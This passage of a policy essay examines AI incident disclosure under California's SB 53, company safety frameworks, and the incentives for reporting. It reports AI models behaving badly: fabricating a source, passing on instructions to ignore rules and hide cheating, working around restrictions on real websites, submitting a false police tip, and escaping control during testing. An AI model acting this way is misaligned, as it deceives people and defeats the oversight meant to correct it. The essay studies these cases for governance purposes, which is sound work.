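Mandated disclosure had even less to do with the first reports on misbehaving models. OpenAI's staff had known about the German wiki since the spring. After Reuters exposed this, OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the episode because the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. It promised to develop criteria for such cases, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI had also admitted some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems,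 only after outsiders made them public.

OpenAI published the criteria on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag an incident, and investigators then decide whether to publish it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within 6 business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but it has set no deadline for complex cases (Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*). The most serious cases are likely to be complex.

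OpenAI released six reports with the framework. One described a test from October 2025 in which a model couldn't find the information it needed, so it uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite it as a source. In another case, an unreleased model passed on instructions telling an agent to ignore OpenAI's rules and hide its cheating. The second case comes closest to what developers must report under SB 53 because it involves deception, but the law requires them to report deception only when it also materially increases catastrophic risk.

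The company acknowledged that the six reports covered neither all its known cases nor the full range of severity. It later told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. (The two categories may not match exactly.)

These reports give outsiders information that SB 53 doesn't require, but OpenAI can stop publishing them at any time. OpenAI would be legally bound to the six-day and 12-day targets if it had put them in the framework it must follow under California law.

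On 9 October, Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

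In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam. They called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

A false tip that hurt nobody would almost certainly fall outside California's definition of a critical safety incident. Anthropic had other reasons to disclose it. It had seen what happened when Reuters found an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed, and OpenAI had just set a precedent for publishing. Anthropic was also about six weeks from selling shares to the public, and hiding an incident could have led to shareholder lawsuits. If that risk influenced the decision, mandated disclosure did play a part, but through securities law.

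The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot also reported misbehaviour by their models. Both reports, like Anthropic's, came months after the event. As a Chinese company, Moonshot had little reason to worry about California's attorney general, which again suggests that the summer's scandals did more than SB 53 to prompt these reports.

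The suspension of internet access is a real change in how Anthropic tests its models, and it matches what OpenAI did. By November OpenAI believed that developers should train frontier models with no live internet access, and it was using teams of its own strongest models to look for ways out. The two companies seem to have learned the same lesson from similar accidents. Public reports let a third company learn it without having an accident, which is a good argument for making such reports compulsory.

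### One framework for the law, another for decisions

OpenAI based its decisions about Astra on the Preparedness Framework, but it has named a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as its safety framework under SB 53.

| | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To meet legal requirements in California and Europe | To set out OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks |
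| First published | May 2026 | December 2023 |
| Who runs it | OpenAI's legal department oversees updates | A group of OpenAI's leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, oversees it |
| Loss of control | Three tiers, most of them "exploratory" | No rating, according to the Midas Project |
| Harmful manipulation | Covered, but without tiers | OpenAI took persuasion out in April 2025 |
| Published result for GPT-6 Astra | None | "Critical" for hacking |

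OpenAI (2026) explained that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Companies have reasonable grounds for keeping a voluntary policy separate from the document the law requires. They may promise more if a broken promise doesn't automatically expose them to a fine, and researchers can revise a voluntary policy without asking a lawyer about every sentence.

A developer's important promises may then be unenforceable, while those that are enforceable seem to play little part in its decisions. In February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could answer the same complaint today by saying that California law binds it to a different document.

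That answer might fail, because OpenAI wrote in the newer framework that the two documents together describe its practices, and it referred readers to the older one for details of how it governs releases. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to both. There is also no evidence that OpenAI wrote the newer framework to escape the February complaint. It already had enough reason to prepare a compliance document, because the European Commission was about to gain the power to fine developers.

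The entry on manipulation shows how a law can change a document without changing much else. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in 2025. The EU's code requires signatories to address harmful manipulation, so the risk is back in OpenAI's legal framework. But OpenAI wrote there that its approach remains exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That may well be right, since an election interference campaign is easier to spot in progress than to predict from a test. But this approach also lets OpenAI add the risk to its framework without committing to a new test.

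Anthropic also has two documents. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go further than the law or differ from it. The researchers who scored companies' frameworks in 2025 assessed the scaling policy because it was more comprehensive.

### Promises that depend on rivals

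In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy and dropped the commitment to pause on its own if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping wouldn't help anyone while competitors raced ahead.

This argument has some merit. If Anthropic paused for a year and a less careful company took the lead, the world could end up less safe. But a promise to pause is only useful when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and it will nearly always have competitors then. Anthropic knew it had rivals when it made the promise.

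SB 53 did not prevent the change. If the commitment was only in the scaling policy, Anthropic could remove it without changing its compliance framework, the document that binds it in California. If the commitment had also been in the framework, Anthropic could still have removed it as long as it published a reason.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has let the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Several companies similarly measure risk relative to their competitors, and the researchers who scored the frameworks warned that this could let standards fall across the industry. If company A cuts its testing from eight weeks to six because B did, and B then cuts to four in response to A's cut, both have followed their frameworks, but B's testing time has halved.

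Other promises were weak from the start. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the 2025 version "isn't much of a commitment", partly because OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how it would respond to critical capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had to work this out in a hurry in August 2026, while rewriting a document that mostly dated from 2023. If OpenAI adds specific safeguards for these capabilities, the rewrite will be a real improvement, although it may again be a voluntary policy.

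### How to look safer without being safer

A surgeon can improve her published death rate by operating better or by turning away patients who are likely to die. Suppose she operates on 80 routine patients, each with a 1 percent risk of death, and 20 very sick ones, each with a 10 percent risk. She can expect 2.8 deaths per 100 operations. If she turns away ten of the sick patients, the rate falls to 2 per 100, although she is no better at surgery.

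Report cards adjust for how ill patients are, but a surgeon can see things about a patient that the adjustment misses. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used national data on elderly patients to compare New York and Pennsylvania, which had published death rates for bypass surgery, with the rest of the country. After the report cards came out, bypass patients in the two states were healthier on average than the trend elsewhere would predict, because surgeons and hospitals were avoiding the sickest. Patients were also better matched to hospitals, but costs rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. The paper concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

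(Kolstad later found that Pennsylvania's report cards also spurred surgeons to improve. Both can be true, since one surgeon may practise harder while another turns patients away.)

AI developers can leave out a difficult test, set a threshold very high, or keep a model in-house, where it needs no transparency report.

GPT-6.1 Astra is an awkward example because the public should want OpenAI not to release a deceptive model. Nobody dies when a company withholds a slightly more persistent chatbot, as a patient might if every surgeon refused to operate. But because OpenAI didn't release the model, it didn't have to publish a report on it. People know about the model's faults mainly because Jain agreed to describe them to the Wall Street Journal. If OpenAI used it internally to write code or run experiments, its own staff and systems would bear some of the risk, and perhaps outsiders would too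 if the model escaped.

OpenAI has reduced this risk by monitoring all internal deployments that use tools, and it introduced an alignment test that a model like Astra must pass before staff can use it. But OpenAI wrote in its legal framework that its procedures cover models deployed externally and only "in some cases" those used internally. So the public must rely mostly on voluntary safeguards for the models that may be most dangerous.

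Companies can also hide a problem by redacting it. Redaction probably matters less for published reports than people fear, because a company that decides how much to summarize rarely needs to redact anything. It matters more when an investigator or auditor asks for the original document.

### Do lawsuits make companies less candid?

California's complaint quotes OpenAI's own research against the company, so other developers may decide to publish less. Shen and colleagues raise a similar worry about California's law on training data.

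So far OpenAI has continued to publish safety information. It announced the September escape five days after it happened, when the company was already under investigation. After the subpoena, it also published the research on monitoring and supervision that later appeared in the complaint. Anthropic published its October report while the state was investigating OpenAI.

This is weak evidence against a chilling effect, though. OpenAI may have expected investigators to find the same information, and a company about to be sued may want to tell its side first. The suit is also less than three weeks old. A better test will be whether OpenAI is still publishing reports on misbehaving models in a year, and whether those reports still include embarrassing findings.

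Lawsuits may weaken developers' promises more than they harm research, because a vague promise is easier to defend in court. The researchers who scored the frameworks accept that detailed commitments create a legal risk, but they think creating that risk is the purpose of such commitments.

A duty to report incidents, with independent checks on compliance, could keep companies candid, but only if hiding an incident would leave them worse off than reporting it.

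Suppose reporting an escape creates a 10 percent chance of a lawsuit that would cost the developer $300 million. The expected cost of reporting is then $30 million. If the developer says nothing, there is a 20 percent chance that somebody finds out, and it then faces the same lawsuit risk plus a $1 million fine. The expected cost of silence is about $6 million, so a company that cared only about money would not report the escape.

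| Chance that someone discovers a hidden incident | Fine needed to make honesty cheaper |
|---|---|
| 20% | More than $120 million |
| 50% | More than $30 million |
| 90% | More than $3.3 million |

With good verification, then, even a fairly modest fine would be enough. Without it, the fine would have to be more than a hundred times the maximum in SB 53. (These numbers are invented, and they ignore the extra anger that a cover-up usually causes, which would make silence more expensive.)

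The EU's code has more demanding reporting rules than California's law. Signatories must tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt, and about serious harm to property within 15 days. They must also explain the root cause, send updates at least every four weeks until the problem is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A company would struggle to meet these requirements with a vague paragraph.

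A duty to report can't make a company disclose what it never notices. OpenAI could announce the September escape quickly because its monitoring caught it. A rival with no monitoring might have had the same accident, reported nothing and looked safer. To prevent this, a law would have to require monitoring as well, or let auditors look for incidents the company missed.

METR describes the Illinois audits as checks on procedure, not on whether the models are safe. An auditor could catch a developer that promised to determine risk tiers and never did, but would have no reason to object to one that had promised almost nothing. The audits also don't cover incident reports, so a developer that hid a model's escape might pass.
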